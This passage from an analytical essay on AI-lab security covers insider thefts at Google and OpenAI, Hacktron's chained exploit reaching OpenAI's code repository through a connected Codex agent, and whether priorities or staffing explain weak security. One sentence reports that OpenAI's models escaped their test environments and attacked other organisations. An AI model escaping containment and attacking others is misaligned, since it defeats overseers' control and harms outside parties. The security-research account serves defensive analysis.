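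The sources also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments where it tested models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security. A spokesperson said the company's recent actions "show that programme doing its job". OpenAI also said it keeps its model weights and much of its most sensitive work outside the main repository, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' five sources agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work.

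The complaints and the reply are mostly compatible. OpenAI could have protected its weights well while letting employees read far too much about how it made them. Its reply also describes current practice, whereas many of the complaints are about earlier years.

Some independent evidence supports the complaint about access. Researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, got from a bug in OpenAI's public community forum to the company's main code repository in less than 72 hours, as Plumb (2026) described in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*. They used Anthropic's Claude to help combine two serious flaws and take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee had connected OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to the repository, which gave the researchers a way in. They proposed one harmless change to the code and stopped, without reading the source code or testing how much further they could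 go.

Hacktron's work shows that one compromised employee account could lead to the company's main codebase. It doesn't show that a thief would have found the most valuable secrets there, and it provides no evidence about the weights.

In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives a separate warning about a specific risk. They worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of another New York Times story. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI's models later escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Containing AI agents is, however, a somewhat different job from keeping thieves out.

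### Incidents at Google and Anthropic

An earlier insider case involved Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged him with four counts of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The department alleged that he had moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026, while the case against Alfozan still rests on allegations.

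Ding worked for Google, not DeepMind, so DeepMind's security chief was probably not responsible for stopping him. Royal Hansen, who had come from finance, probably led Google's central security organisation at the time. But he had a large department of experienced engineers under him, and Google had trained four of the seven people who have led security at the three leading labs. Ding still got files out, so experience at Google doesn't guarantee that someone can protect a lab, though it may be excellent preparation.

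Much less is public about Anthropic. In September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that the company had described its response to some incidents and announced new safeguards. These include automated monitoring for misuse by customers, so the incidents may have had little to do with theft from Anthropic. Anthropic has also told investors that people sought jobs there under false identities, but this does not show that they stole anything.

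No well-documented theft of Anthropic's research secrets seems to be public. This could mean that Anthropic is better protected, that it has been lucky, or that it failed to notice a theft or chose not to disclose one.

### Why the incidents can't rank backgrounds

| Incident | Probable security leader | Leader's earlier background |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's forum, early 2023 | Matt Knight | Security start-up |
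| Ding's theft from Google, before March 2024 | Royal Hansen | Finance |
| Hacktron's access to OpenAI's code, by September 2026 | Dane Stuckey | Palantir, probably some government-related work |
| Recorder at OpenAI, September 2026 | Dane Stuckey, perhaps with Aristedes Mahairas | Palantir; FBI |

This table is weak evidence against hiring from start-ups, finance, Palantir or the FBI, because it covers only four incidents and one more disclosure could change the ranking completely. Anthropic's security chiefs, who came from Google and Netflix, are missing from the table, but little can be inferred about Google or Netflix from this because so little is known about Anthropic's incidents.

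How many security incidents the public hears about depends on much more than how often a lab fails. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion more than a year later, because two people talked to a newspaper. It learned of the recorder because OpenAI found it and the FBI made an arrest. A security team that finds more intruders can therefore look worse than one that misses them.

Suppose attackers target a famous lab 100 times and an obscure one ten times. The famous lab stops 97 attacks, and discovers and discloses the other three. The obscure lab stops eight and never notices the other two. The public would see three failures at the famous lab and none at the obscure one, although the famous lab stopped 97 per cent of attacks and the obscure one 80 per cent.

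Attacks also become more frequent and more capable over time. OpenAI's secrets were worth far more in 2026 than in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. Hacktron's small team had help from an AI model that wasn't available in 2023. Stuckey probably faced harder conditions than Knight, so comparing their incidents would be unfair to him even if all of them were public.

Both men also worked within limits that other executives had a large part in setting. Employees were complaining about OpenAI's security roughly two years before Stuckey arrived. A CISO can recommend splitting up a shared code repository, but the engineers who use it have to do much of the work, and someone more senior usually has to approve delaying a product for it.

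### Too few skilled people, or too little priority?

The two main explanations for a lab's poor security are that it couldn't find enough good security staff or that its managers gave other work priority. More recruitment from any source should help with a shortage, but if managers put other work first, a better-qualified team might write better warnings without making the lab more secure.

The complaints at OpenAI are better explained by the company's priorities than by a shortage of qualified people. Employees had already identified the broad access to code and told management about it. Limiting access to what people need is standard advice, and putting a camera in an executive conference room does not take rare expertise. Executives responded to the 2026 warning about monitoring by citing a release schedule, not a lack of qualified people.

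Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, made the argument more generally, writing that AI leaders in such close competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". His view is evidence of how the company looked to a researcher, but he may not have known what its security team asked for or received.

OpenAI says a quarter of its product engineers took part in its previous security sprint, which broadly supports Reuters' report of a reassignment in August. If OpenAI could spare that many engineers once security became urgent, it could probably have spared some earlier, though it might not have had enough specialists to direct their work.

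A shortage could still explain part of the delay. A team with few reviewers will postpone some reviews of test environments, and splitting up a large codebase without breaking the tools that depend on it takes skilled engineers. Shortages matter more for harder jobs, such as detecting a state intelligence agency, because relatively few people have experience doing them.

The two explanations are also hard to tell apart from outside. Managers who care little about security approve fewer security jobs, which leaves a team that is too small and looks much like a failure to recruit. Unfilled vacancies at high salaries would suggest a shortage of candidates, and rejected requests for staff would be evidence of low priority. OpenAI seems to have published no information on either.

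Some of the openness may have been deliberate. Reuters' sources said that extra controls could slow work and complicate the stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. Relatively open research practices also help the labs recruit and encourage creative work. In 2024 the danger from a theft also seemed smaller. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that it probably wouldn't be hugely harmful to society if someone else had its latest technology. An executive who believed that could reasonably accept more risk of theft to get faster research.

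That defence is weaker in 2026, because models are far more capable and the labs have had years of warnings. The priority executives gave security is therefore the better explanation for the weaknesses that OpenAI's employees described, though the evidence comes from one company and largely from people unhappy with it. A security chief from Google, the NSA or the AI safety community would also have had to persuade executives to accept slower work.
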